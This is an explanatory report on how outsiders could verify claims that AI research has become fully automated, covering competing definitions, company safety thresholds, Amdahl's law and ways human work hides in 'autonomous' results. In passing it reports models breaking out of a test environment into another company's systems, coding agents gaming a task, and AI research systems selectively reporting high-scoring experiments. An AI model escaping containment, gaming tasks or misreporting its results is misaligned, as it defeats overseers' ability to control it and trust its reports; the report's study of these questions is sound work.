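# Verifying the claim that AI research has become fully automated

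## What AI research involves and who says it is being automated

AI research means developing and improving AI systems. It includes engineering, running experiments, analyzing results and deciding what to pursue. The companies that build the most capable systems now use their own AI models for a growing part of this work, and some aim to automate all of it. If one announces that it has succeeded, outsiders will have to decide whether to believe it while most of the evidence is inside the company.

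The idea predates these companies. In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion", with machines designing ever better machines. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) starts from Good's prediction and reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government and universities. Participants with strong views expected either rapid progress towards highly automated research or slower progress that levels off early. Some observers consider the use of AI for research no more dramatic than the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

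### Six phases of the work

Economists who study automation usually break jobs down into tasks. Their standard tool in the United States is O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations, but its entry for computer researchers is too vague to help here. One listed task is to analyze problems and "develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, attempted a more detailed breakdown in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It lists more than sixty tasks that people perform at leading AI companies, sorted into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

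To illustrate what the phases involve, suppose a team has a new recipe for post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. The recipe works on a small model.

- **Decide.** Someone has to choose whether to try the recipe at full scale, which uses up computing power that other teams want.
- **Design.** A researcher works out which experiment would show that the new recipe beats the old one, and what to hold constant.
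- **Build.** Engineers write the code for the experiment and prepare the data. They may also need practice environments, which are simulated tasks that a model attempts over and over while a score rewards success.
- **Run.** The team starts a training run, the long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs better. Someone watches the run, catches problems as they emerge and brings it back to a healthy course.
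- **Analyze.** The new model scores oddly well on one test, and a researcher has to find out whether the recipe worked or the code has a bug.
- **Communicate.** The team writes a memo with the main findings, and the people who allocate computing power read it before they decide what comes next.

In 2025, Toner and colleagues found AI more useful for the tasks of research engineers, such as writing code and fixing bugs, than for those of research scientists, such as forming hypotheses and choosing among ideas. One company employee at their workshop described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments, far more than one person could have made. By late 2026, AI systems were also proposing and testing their own ideas in some projects, according to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on November 30. People still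 set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Epoch AI also rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgments, which it calls quite subjective. A claim of full automation is largely a claim that the important tasks have moved from level 4 to level 5. That change is hard to see from outside, because a person may keep approving outputs long after the approval has stopped making any difference.

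Another difficulty with any such list, as Epoch AI concedes, is that it describes how people do research today. AI systems that share information in other ways may never need to write a memo, and they might make progress using methods very different from current ones. A company could then automate its research completely even though its AI systems never did several of the tasks on the list. The list also covers only the research itself. Companies also have to raise money, hire staff and buy computers, and someone who hears that "AI research" has been automated should ask whether the speaker includes any of that work.

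### What a model can do and what a company has handed over

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when it can take many steps on its own using tools such as a code editor and a computing cluster. For example, it can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. An agent's harness is the software, instructions and rules it runs within. The harness determines, among other things, which tools the agent can use, how long it may work and what counts as finished. The same model can do much better in one harness than in another, so every result reflects both the model and the harness.

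Researchers usually measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. In CORE-Bench, for instance, the agent receives the code behind a published scientific paper and must install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the output. When the benchmark appeared in September 2024, the best agent scored about 21.5% on the hardest tasks. In December 2025 a newer model reached 95.5%, and one of CORE-Bench's creators declared the benchmark solved.

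A score like that is evidence of what a model can do under test conditions, but only weak evidence of what a company has actually handed over to it. As an example from the wider economy, Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. Its explanation is that benchmarks must be quick to run and to score automatically, so their designers choose clean tasks with clear endings. Much real work is messier and more open-ended. In AI research, for example, someone may have to coordinate five projects at once across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion of success.

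A company may also give AI work that no benchmark covers, as with the thousand practice environments, so outsiders who follow only test scores will underestimate how much has changed. Test scores and evidence of what companies delegate both matter for a claim of full automation, but the claim is about practice. It means that people no longer contribute, or that their contributions no longer matter, and a model's score cannot establish either.

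### The public claims

OpenAI has set the best-known target. In a livestream in late October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goals of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and, as quoted in MIT Sloan ME's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The press quickly made these goals sound more ambitious, as in Harvey (2025), *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*.

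OpenAI's later wording is narrower. In *Research acceleration* (2026), dated September 6, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the intern goal. By an intern it meant a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher planned for 2028 would also set its own research questions, but OpenAI describes it as working "under human supervision". OpenAI could therefore meet its 2028 target on time and still have people directing the work. It also wrote that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human help.

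Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a bolder prediction in May 2026. In *Automating AI Research*, he put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" at 30% by the end of 2027 and at least 60% by the end of 2028. He did not expect it in 2026, but thought that a small model, well behind the best, might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two.

Clark's case rests on public test results, including those from CORE-Bench and from an Anthropic task in which models make the training code for a small language model run as fast as possible. The average speedup on that task rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of four times. Humans were still ahead at post-training small models, where the best agents scored 25% to 28%, against 51% for the versions that human teams had produced.

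Clark concluded from this that AI could already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but that it was still an open question whether it could automate research in the narrower sense. Clark thinks the field needs little invention. Researchers mostly scale up a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and scale up again, and ideas on the order of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare. An uncreative AI could therefore do most of this work and improve itself, though more slowly than an inventive one. In May Clark had not yet seen AI produce transformative new ideas, which is why the figure for 2027 is only half as high. Clark also said that if automation has not arrived by the end of 2028, the current approach to AI probably has some fundamental deficiency.

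Clark's forecast can be read in two ways. "No-human-involved" research describes how research is done, but Clark explains the phrase as a system powerful enough that it "could plausibly" build its own successor, which describes what the system can do. A company might own such a system for a year and keep its researchers at work throughout, in which case the forecast would be right about capability but wrong about practice.

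Other forecasters give later dates. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, used a simple model to estimate that AI will have automated over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, according to the American think tank IFP. Even that would not necessarily mean full automation. As AI takes over the easier tasks, the ones left to people become the bottleneck, so the last one percent could limit how fast research moves overall.

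The third statement came from employees of several competing AI companies, who published a short open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, 2026. It had 1,224 signatures at first and, according to Willison, 1,324 within days. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. A little under half of the early signatures came from Anthropic.

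*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reprints the full text of the letter. In its one sentence on how far automation has come, the signers write that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They warn of a real risk that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, as *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) also stresses.

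The letter is therefore evidence of what well-placed people believe, and they hedged that belief. The hedges tend to be dropped when others repeat the claim. IFP's August 2026 policy report gives the letter's first claim as "Frontier AI companies are close to fully automating AI R&D", which omits "believe they could be" and adds "fully", a word the signers did not write. In their statements, OpenAI, Clark and the employees do not claim that full automation has happened.

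### What depends on the answer

Toner and colleagues describe two ways in which automated research could make AI more dangerous. First, people would understand and control less of the research, because AI systems would do more of it and leave less of it in a form that people can read. Competition would also discourage companies from stopping to check. Second, people would have less time to respond. If capabilities that once took a year to develop arrive in a month, governments and companies have a month to notice them, test them and prepare defenses.

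Clark uses a hypothetical calculation to illustrate the loss of control. If a method for keeping AI systems faithful to human intentions is 99.9% accurate, and each generation of AI trains the next so that the errors multiply, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations (0.999 to the power of 50) and about 61% after 500. Real errors may not compound so neatly, and people who check each generation could correct some of them, which is one reason to find out whether people still do.

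Some rules and company pledges may also depend on whether AI research has been automated. OpenAI's safety policy has a "critical" risk level at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. The pledge takes effect only when somebody decides that the threshold has been crossed, and outsiders may not learn of the decision. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the episode might have reached the critical level, but OpenAI did not confirm whether it had. IFP wants the government to set a similar threshold for automated research. The government would specify in advance which activities would pose severe risks and, once a company crosses the line, give it incentives to move computing power and staff into safety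 work or into spreading existing AI more widely. Such a policy needs a reliable way to tell that the line has been crossed, and the first transparency laws for advanced AI offer little help so far. Toner and colleagues found that these laws did not focus on signs of research automation, and that the public depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release.

### Two ways to be wrong

Companies have reasons to announce that AI research is fully automated when it is not, and outsiders can believe them. Investors fund attempts to automate it. Clark mentions a startup, Recursive Superintelligence, that raised $500 million for this purpose. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) cautions that Anthropic did not let METR publish many of the data points from METR's assessment of faster research at Anthropic, and that a company about to sell shares to the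 public gains from an impression of acceleration. A team can also make a false claim sincerely, by describing a result as the work of AI and forgetting the colleague who restarted the run twice and threw out the bad data. If governments believed a false announcement, they might rush into bad policy, and IFP gives the example of a broad ban on new data centers.

The opposite mistake is to miss automation that has already happened. Toner and colleagues think it possible that research could accelerate enormously in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside it, so there may be no announcement to examine. Dean Ball, who by July 2026 was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that the change is unlikely to come as one recognizable event and will take place almost entirely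 out of public view. The staff list might not change. Researchers could keep their titles and approve hundreds of experiments a day that they no longer have time to read. The company could then truthfully say that a person signs off on everything, and might prefer to say so if the alternative were pledging to pause.

Guarding against one of these mistakes can make the other more likely. A skeptic who rejects any claim of full automation while people still appear in the records will rarely believe a false announcement, but will also miss full automation at a company where the people who sign off on the work approve everything.

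## What "fully automated" has to mean before it can be checked

Writers use "fully automated" in at least four ways: no person took part in the research, people took part but progress would barely slow without them, AI does a stated share of the tasks, such as 99%, or AI could keep its whole supply chain running with no people left. If people at a company still approved everything, that would make the claim false in one of these senses and be irrelevant in another. An outsider would therefore look for different evidence in each case.

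### No person took part

Full automation in the absence sense means that no person contributed to the research within a stated boundary and period. Toner and colleagues come close to this when they describe the whole process as "being driven by AI systems". An outsider can test such a claim by looking for traces of people, such as messages to the agents, edits to the code, restarts of failed runs or payments to contractors. One solid trace is enough to refute the claim, but clean records can only support it, because somebody may have helped in a conversation that nobody wrote down.

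No laboratory could ever meet the absence sense if it were read literally, because people wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and somebody has to start the first agent. Anyone who wants to use this sense therefore has to allow some people to be involved, and the choice of which people matters a lot.

Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, has a question titled *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* Three judges are to review the top 20 AI research papers of December 2026, and the question resolves yes if at least ten qualify. A paper qualifies if an agent took a single broad goal and did the rest, from reading the literature to writing up, while a person only approved, rejected or slightly redirected the work at natural stopping points. Everything the person contributed must fit into fewer than ten short instructions. But the number of instructions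 is a crude measure of what someone contributed. "The effect comes from duplicated data, so remove the duplicates and start again" might be the most important idea in the paper, yet it counts as one short instruction, the same as "also try it on math".

The other question, Manifold's *Any frontier AI company states AI fully managed >$1M training run*, concerns a single training run. A person may approve the start of the run, but after that the agent must be able to change the settings without review. The run is disqualified if a person has to approve a restart after a failure. The title sets the cost threshold at more than $1 million, but the detailed criteria set it at more than $10 million.

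### People took part but progress did not depend on them

AI research is fully automated in the dispensability sense if removing any people still involved would barely slow progress. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, proposed a test for this in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. If the leading AI company fired all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks slowed by less than 25%, Cotra would call its AI research (nearly) fully automated. At the 25% limit, a year's progress would take 16 months. She gave a 10% chance that this test would be met by the end of 2026, and thought that at the time of writing, progress would more or less stop without the staff. By March she had posted that she had underestimated AI capabilities again, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026).

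Cotra called her threshold "pretty arbitrary", since a smaller or bigger number would make the milestone more or less extreme. She later wrote on Planned Obsolescence that changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecast for people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

In that post, Cotra also placed the 25% test on a longer scale. A field reaches what she calls adequacy when machines could make any progress without people, even very slowly. Farming has not reached it, because even with modern machinery it would stop altogether without people. A field reaches parity when removing the machines would do more damage than removing the people. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would speed the work up, as is already true of winning as many chess games as possible per dollar. The 25% threshold lies somewhat beyond parity. Cotra thought AI research was probably still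 short of adequacy, though she was not sure. She doubted that anyone would notice when it got there, because no company would hand over its research to agents that could only just manage it.

The same difficulty affects the whole dispensability sense, because it concerns what would happen if people left, and they have not left. Seeing people at work is therefore no evidence against the claim, and even an empty office is only weak evidence for it, since the agents may be stuck. The most direct evidence would come from keeping people out of some of the work and comparing the results.

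### A share of the tasks

Percentages sound easier to check. But a company that has automated 95% of its research may be a long way from one that has automated all of it, as a formula from computer engineering called Amdahl's law shows. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work, and does it *k* times faster than people would. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Suppose a project would take people 100 days, and AI works 20 times faster than they do. If AI takes over 95% of the work, that part shrinks from 95 days to 4.75. People still need 5 days for the remaining 5%, which is now more than half of the project's 9.75 days. The project as a whole is about 10.3 times faster. It would be about 16.8 times faster if AI did 99% of the work, and 20 times faster if AI did all of it.

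When AI does its part of the work in almost no time, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *s*), which is 20 for a share of 95% and 100 for a share of 99%. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses this limit in its forecast. The forecast starts from an educated guess that AI had automated between 25% and 50% of the tasks by January 2026, which implies a speed-up of between 1.33 and 2. The model makes the deliberately cautious assumption that the share approaches 100% but never reaches it.

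The formula assumes that the mix of tasks stays fixed and that the tasks are done one after another. If people and AI could do their parts at the same time, the project above would take 5 days instead of 9.75. The mix can also change. A contributor to the forum discussion *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* accepts that a process can go only as fast as its slowest step allows, but adds that an AI with excellent judgment about which experiments to run could partly make up for slow work elsewhere, because it would need fewer experiments.

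The formula also assumes that people keep doing their 5%. Without them, the project would take no longer if AI could do that part as fast as they did, but would never finish if AI could not do it at all. The project takes 9.75 days with people, and to pass Cotra's test it would have to finish within 13 days without them. AI needs 4.75 days for the part it already does, which leaves 8.25 days for the work that took people 5. AI would therefore have to do that work at no less than about 60% of human speed, and an outsider cannot tell from the 95% figure whether it can.

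It is also unclear what the percentage counts. If 59 of 60 tasks on a list are automated, the share is 98%, even if the remaining task is deciding what to try. Counting actions is worse. The company employee who used AI to produce about a thousand practice environments would be counted as doing a tiny fraction of the work, although most of those environments would never have existed without AI and nobody had lost a job to them. A stated share means little without the list of tasks and the weight of each, preferably in hours of skilled human work.

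### AI that could survive without people

The most demanding definition covers far more than research. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) imagines that every human suddenly dies. A self-sufficient population of AI systems could go on copying itself indefinitely by running robots that mine quartz, make chips, construct buildings and repair power plants. If people were still maintaining the power plants when they died, the AI systems might fail even if they could have learned to do that work. Writing in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also expects an ambiguous period when a few people still do odd jobs along the supply chain and nobody knows how replaceable they are.

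Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty. Their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, also covers a weaker version of self-sufficiency, in which people with cameras and earpieces do physical work under AI direction. Cotra suggested that a thousand unskilled people might be enough. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, because a robot that does 99% of a job at a mine in Chile may still need somebody there for the rest.

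Outsiders could check this definition more easily than the others, since mines and chip factories are hard to hide. But it is a poor test of a claim about AI research, because a company could fully automate its research while people elsewhere still mine quartz. Cotra also keeps separate milestones for AI research and AI production.

### What companies and forecasters have put in writing

The companies' safety policies set their own milestones, most of which describe what a model could do. The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated AI research that can be met in either of two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models "would be able to fully substitute" for all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI capabilities improve, or look set to improve, at double their earlier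 rate, plausibly because of automation. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain from computing power and better algorithms together, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of improvement. Anthropic (2026) added that clarification in April, after readers pointed out that the previous wording allowed either interpretation.

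Google's February 2025 thresholds, as quoted in Manifold's *When will a Google AI system achieve an "Autonomy level 1"*, follow a similar pattern. A model reaches one if it can "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a competitive cost" compared with people who use AI tools, and the other if it substantially accelerates progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also tracks AI self-improvement. Its "critical" level requires either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects, with some justification, that OpenAI defined neither a generation nor "several months".

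Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, define their milestone by ability, as Clark's forecast does. Their milestone is systems that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Under either definition, a model that could replace every researcher may not have replaced any. Faster progress would not prove full automation either, because people with much better tools could double the pace and still be indispensable. Ability is also getting harder for the companies to assess. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, which concerned entry-level research work, but conceded that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

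Forecasters often avoid the problem by asking what a company will announce. Metaculus (2025), another forecasting site, asks when Google will "first report" that a system has reached its levels, and Metaculus (2025) uses the same wording for Anthropic. If a system reached a level but the company missed it or kept it quiet, that would not count. An announcement does not always settle the question, either. After OpenAI declared in September that it had reached its research intern goal, the forecasting company FutureSearch gave only a 43% chance that this met a research-intern milestone, because the milestone required an "autonomous" system.

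### Who counts

To be checkable, the claim must specify whose work would count against it. A workable rule is to count anyone whose knowledge or judgment went into the research during the period, whoever employs them, and to exclude people who only kept the facilities running.

The work of data labellers, who write or grade example answers for models to learn from, should count as AI research. Toner and colleagues include data collection in AI research, and labellers' judgments influence what a model learns. Cotra's test leaves labellers out unless they are technical staff, so a company could fire every researcher, keep two thousand contractors to grade answers, and still pass the test. Work by contractors who debug code or review results should count too.

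It is less clear whether technicians' work counts as research. Epoch AI includes maintaining large computing clusters in its list of research tasks, while Toner and colleagues place hardware management outside the core of research. Replacing a dead chip can safely be left out of the definition, but an engineer who works out that a faulty chip has corrupted a week of results, and decides which ones to discard, is doing research. Toner and colleagues also count designing better hardware as AI research when it improves AI, so a claim that covers only software should be labelled as such.

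Managers who set goals are the hardest case, because deciding what to pursue is part of AI research. Cotra allows people to set goals that would take a human team years, such as "develop more sample-efficient optimization algorithms". That goal specifies what to achieve but leaves open how to achieve it. If managers write a new goal every morning, they are directing the experiments. A claim that permits goal-setting covers somewhat less than all AI research, and the company should publish the goals, or at least let an examiner read them, so that someone can check whether they already contained the research ideas.

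Much the same applies to decisions about money. A finance officer who approves one budget a quarter has little influence on the research, but someone who picks three of ten proposed training runs has a great deal, because computing power is scarce. If that person accepts whatever the agents recommend, the approval may have no real effect, but only the company's records could show this.

The condition should hold for at least one full cycle, from the choice of what to try to a finished model that then works on the next one. If a company removed its researchers, the agents might carry on with existing plans for a while. Cotra expected agents left alone to stop making progress "within weeks", so a trial of a few days could look like a success. A company could also commission a year's worth of labelled data just before the period begins, so it should disclose any human work it stockpiled beforehand.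 Six months seems a reasonable minimum at present, though a faster or slower cycle would change that.

### One laboratory, several verdicts

Imagine a laboratory where AI agents do everything between a research goal and a finished model. Four directors write a goal each quarter, 300 contractors label data, and the remaining researchers approve each project without changing anything. AI does 97% of the research, measured in hours of human work. It costs eight times as much as the staff it could replace. Capabilities are improving at 1.5 times the old rate. Suppose we also know that progress would slow by 15% without the technical staff, and by 40% without the contractors as well.

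| Definition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No person took part | Fails | Directors set goals and contractors label data |
| Fewer than ten short instructions per project (Manifold) | Probably passes | Researchers only approve, but judges might count the labels |
| Less than 25% slower without technical staff (Planned Obsolescence) | Passes | Progress slows by 15% |
| The same test, with contractors removed too | Fails | Progress slows by 40% |
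| AI does 99% of the work | Fails | The share is 97% |
| AI could replace the research staff within five times the cost (Anthropic) | Fails | It costs eight times as much |
| Capabilities improve at double the old rate (Anthropic) | Fails | The rate is one and a half times as high |
| AI could survive without people (Planned Obsolescence) | Fails | People make the chips |

The laboratory's chief executive could announce full automation and a critic could deny it without either getting a fact wrong. To prevent this, the claim has to specify its scope, period, permitted human roles and threshold, and the company should set all of them before it sees the results. The wording below uses the dispensability sense and borrows Cotra's 25% because no less arbitrary number is available. For the absence sense, the wording's last sentence would become "Nobody else, employee or contractor, contributed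 anything during those six months."

> From January 1 to June 30, 2027, [company]'s research on the software and training of its most capable language models depended on people in only three ways: named managers wrote the research goals listed below, a finance officer approved one total budget each quarter, and technicians installed, powered and repaired the computers. If everyone else, including contractors, had contributed nothing during those six months, progress on [named measures] would have been less than 25% slower.

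## Where human work can hide in an "autonomous" result

A claim worded like that is false if progress depended on anyone outside the three permitted roles, so an examiner has to find everyone who helped, including people the company forgot or preferred not to mention. A hidden human contribution is human work that a result depends on but its description omits.

The table follows a research run from the choice of problem to the published result.

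| When | What people may supply | Trace it leaves | How an examiner would look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | The problem | Planning notes, rejected ideas | Ask for every problem the team considered |
| Before | The harness | Old versions of the instructions and tools | Check what changed after each failed trial |
| Before | The scoring code | Version history with authors' names | Check who wrote it and whether anyone changed it after seeing results |
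| Before | Training data made by experts | Contracts and invoices | Compare the data's subject and date with those of the result |
| During | Hints and clarified rules | Messages to the agent, edited instruction files | Search the full log for text that no agent wrote |
| During | Restarts and repairs | Gaps in the log, files that changed without a command from the agent | Compare the agent's log with the computing cluster's own record of jobs |
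| After | Selection of the result to show | Output of the other runs, computing bills | Divide the total bill by the cost of one run |
| After | Checking and writing up | Drafts and comments | Compare the agent's raw output with the published version |
| Around | Ideas that other people published | The agent's searches and downloads | Search the literature for the answer, or set a problem whose answer is unpublished |

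### Before the run

People's choice of problem is a contribution that is easy to overlook. Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, found a way to calculate certain constants in arithmetic geometry called eigenweights, and *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that it did so without any human intervention. But the question came from mathematicians who had calculated some of the constants themselves and did not know how to get the rest. An earlier Google model had solved a special case, which encouraged the team to try the general one. People had therefore chosen a problem that was worth solving and plausibly within the agent's reach.

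Setting up an agent's harness also takes human work. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues describe an agent that had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted the app in 45 minutes. Before that, people had spent about eight hours setting up its computer, accounts and logging, and used two practice runs to find and fix faults in the harness.

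How much those eight hours matter depends on whether anyone has to repeat the work. The same setup could submit thousands of apps, as the team points out, so each app would account for only a tiny share of that time. By contrast, the first version of the AI Scientist, a research system from the company Sakana AI and several universities, needed a new handwritten code template for each new topic, according to *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025). An examiner can give the agent an unfamiliar problem and see whether anyone has to change the harness.

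An agent uses scoring code to check whether it is getting closer to its goal, and the person who writes a good test may have done much of the thinking. In one project that Kapoor and colleagues survey, an engineer used Claude to rebuild most of Next.js, a popular web framework, for about $1,100 in model fees. Later analysts doubted that the approach would work as well for other software, because the project had relied on tests and infrastructure that people had already built.

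Human work is hardest to trace when it enters through training data. If experts write a thousand worked solutions and a model trained on them later solves a similar problem, the log may show no human involvement. The contract with the experts may be the only record of their work. Even without such a contract, a model may have practiced on tasks close to those in a test, since some platforms that run tests are also used for training.

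### During the run

An intervention is any human act during a run that changes what the AI does, and a small one can decide the outcome. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a transformer to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed and gamed the task when they worked alone, but one succeeded with human guidance.

Clarifying a rule can also give the agent a hint. If an agent asks whether it may change the test data and a person says no, that answer may save it a day of work on a result nobody would have accepted. Whoever restarts a crashed run may also choose which saved version to go back to, and that choice can throw away a bad idea, even though the restart looks like maintenance.

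A person's messages to the agent are easy to find if the agent's log recorded them. But a person can also edit a file that the agent reads an hour later, and the log will show only that the agent read it. So the examiner needs records from the computers themselves as well as the agent's log.

### After the run

People wrote the final versions of all the Aletheia papers, starting from the agent's output. They did this because they believe that an author is accountable for everything in a paper and that only a person can bear that responsibility. Their work on the text is therefore not evidence that the AI could not have written it.

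Human checking is more likely to matter. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a case in which AI did a much larger share of the discovery than usual, and mathematicians then checked, digested and presented the result. If an agent produces ten proofs and nine are wrong, the person who finds the correct one has done essential work, even without changing a line of it.

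### How a rare success becomes a typical one

Suppose an agent succeeds in 2% of its runs and a company starts 200 of them. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^200 ≈ 0.98

The company can expect about four successes. It can publish the best of them and truthfully report that no person helped during that run. Readers who do not know about the other runs cannot tell this agent from one that succeeds every time. With only 35 runs, the chance of at least one success would still be slightly above 50%. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but copies of the same model often fail for the same reason, in which case extra runs help less.

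Selecting the successful result can also be human work. If a system runs 200 times and a researcher has to read all 200 papers to find the good one, the researcher has done part of the research. If a program can recognize a success, for instance by checking a proof, the 200 runs together are one expensive but automated process.

Results can still be misleading when an AI system, rather than a person, selects which ones to report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two AI research systems on a made-up task that neither could have seen in training. Both systems had access to the final test scores when they chose which experiments to report, and they favored experiments with high scores even when the earlier results were weak. The best of many scores is partly luck, so an examiner should rerun the winning method on fresh data.

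Peer review adds another element of luck. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances. They also cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, and which found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review.

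Computing bills give a rough check on the number of attempts. If one run costs $3,000 and the project spent $600,000 on computing, it could have paid for about 200 full runs. Some of the money may have gone to other things, but a company that reports a single attempt would have to explain the other $597,000.

### The AI Scientist-v2 submission

The best-known case of selection in automated AI research is from 2025. The second version of the AI Scientist started from a workshop's theme, proposed ideas, compared them with published papers, wrote and ran code, drew figures and wrote the paper. It tried several versions of the code in parallel, debugged some that crashed and built on those that another model rated most promising.

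The team submitted three papers written by its system to a workshop at ICLR, another leading conference. Yamada and colleagues wrote that after the initial topic everything ran "without any human intervention or editing", and nobody changed the text, code or results of the papers. But people guided the system's ideas and selected its output. After the system produced about twenty ideas, the team changed its instructions to get more practical ones, and the system produced about twenty more. People picked three of the forty or so, had the system carry out each one several times, and chose the best manuscript for each.

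The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, above the acceptance threshold, and the other two fell below it. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed with the organizers beforehand. The team examined that paper's code and found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%, which could seriously affect the results.

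The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, there was a 97% chance that at least one would get in. At 30% each, the chance would still have been 66%. The workshop also suited the system because it was looking for ideas that had not worked, and the accepted paper reported one. The team wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed review, and did not claim a success rate.

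Lu, Lu and colleagues published a fuller account in Nature in March 2026, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, in which they disclose that they "manually filtered the most promising outputs at each stage". They argue that this only saved money, since the system would otherwise have produced the same papers along with many others. This is a good answer to the suspicion that people wrote the papers, but a weaker one on whether the research was automated, because someone still had to recognize which papers were worth having. One of the team's criteria was whether the code correctly carried out the idea, which is a scientific judgment. The 2025 paper compares the selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit, but a professor who does that is taking part in the research.

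Shorter accounts soon left out the selection. Sakana AI accurately described "unedited, fully AI-generated papers" but didn't mention the filtering. UBC, one of the universities involved, wrote in a news item, *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026), that the system does everything "without the assistance of humans". According to an editorial in The Point, however, peer review had led the team to tone down its original statements about automation.

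A second system, Zochi, from the company Intology, got a paper into the main program of the language research conference ACL in 2025. The main program is harder to get into than a workshop, but people did more of the work. Kirgis and colleagues describe the human role in one place as limited to preparing the manuscript and in another as also covering internal review and the reply to reviewers. Luo and colleagues report that experts also had to verify Zochi's output at three checkpoints before it could continue. Both systems used models that are long out of date, so these cases are better evidence of how people report automation than of what AI can do at the end of 2026.

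### Products that ran on concealed workers

The AI Scientist team disclosed its own part in the work. US authorities have accused two companies of hiding theirs.

The shopping app Nate promised to buy things from any online store with one tap. In April 2025, prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. According to the Justice Department's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, Saniger told investors that AI completed the purchases without people, except in certain "edge cases". The prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors, mostly at a call center in the Philippines, made the purchases by hand. Saniger had raised more than $40 million. These are accusations, and Saniger is presumed innocent.

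Nate had a dashboard that displayed the automation rate, but Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and told employees the figures were a trade secret. Even so, The Information reported on the human workers in 2022, according to Fortune (2025).

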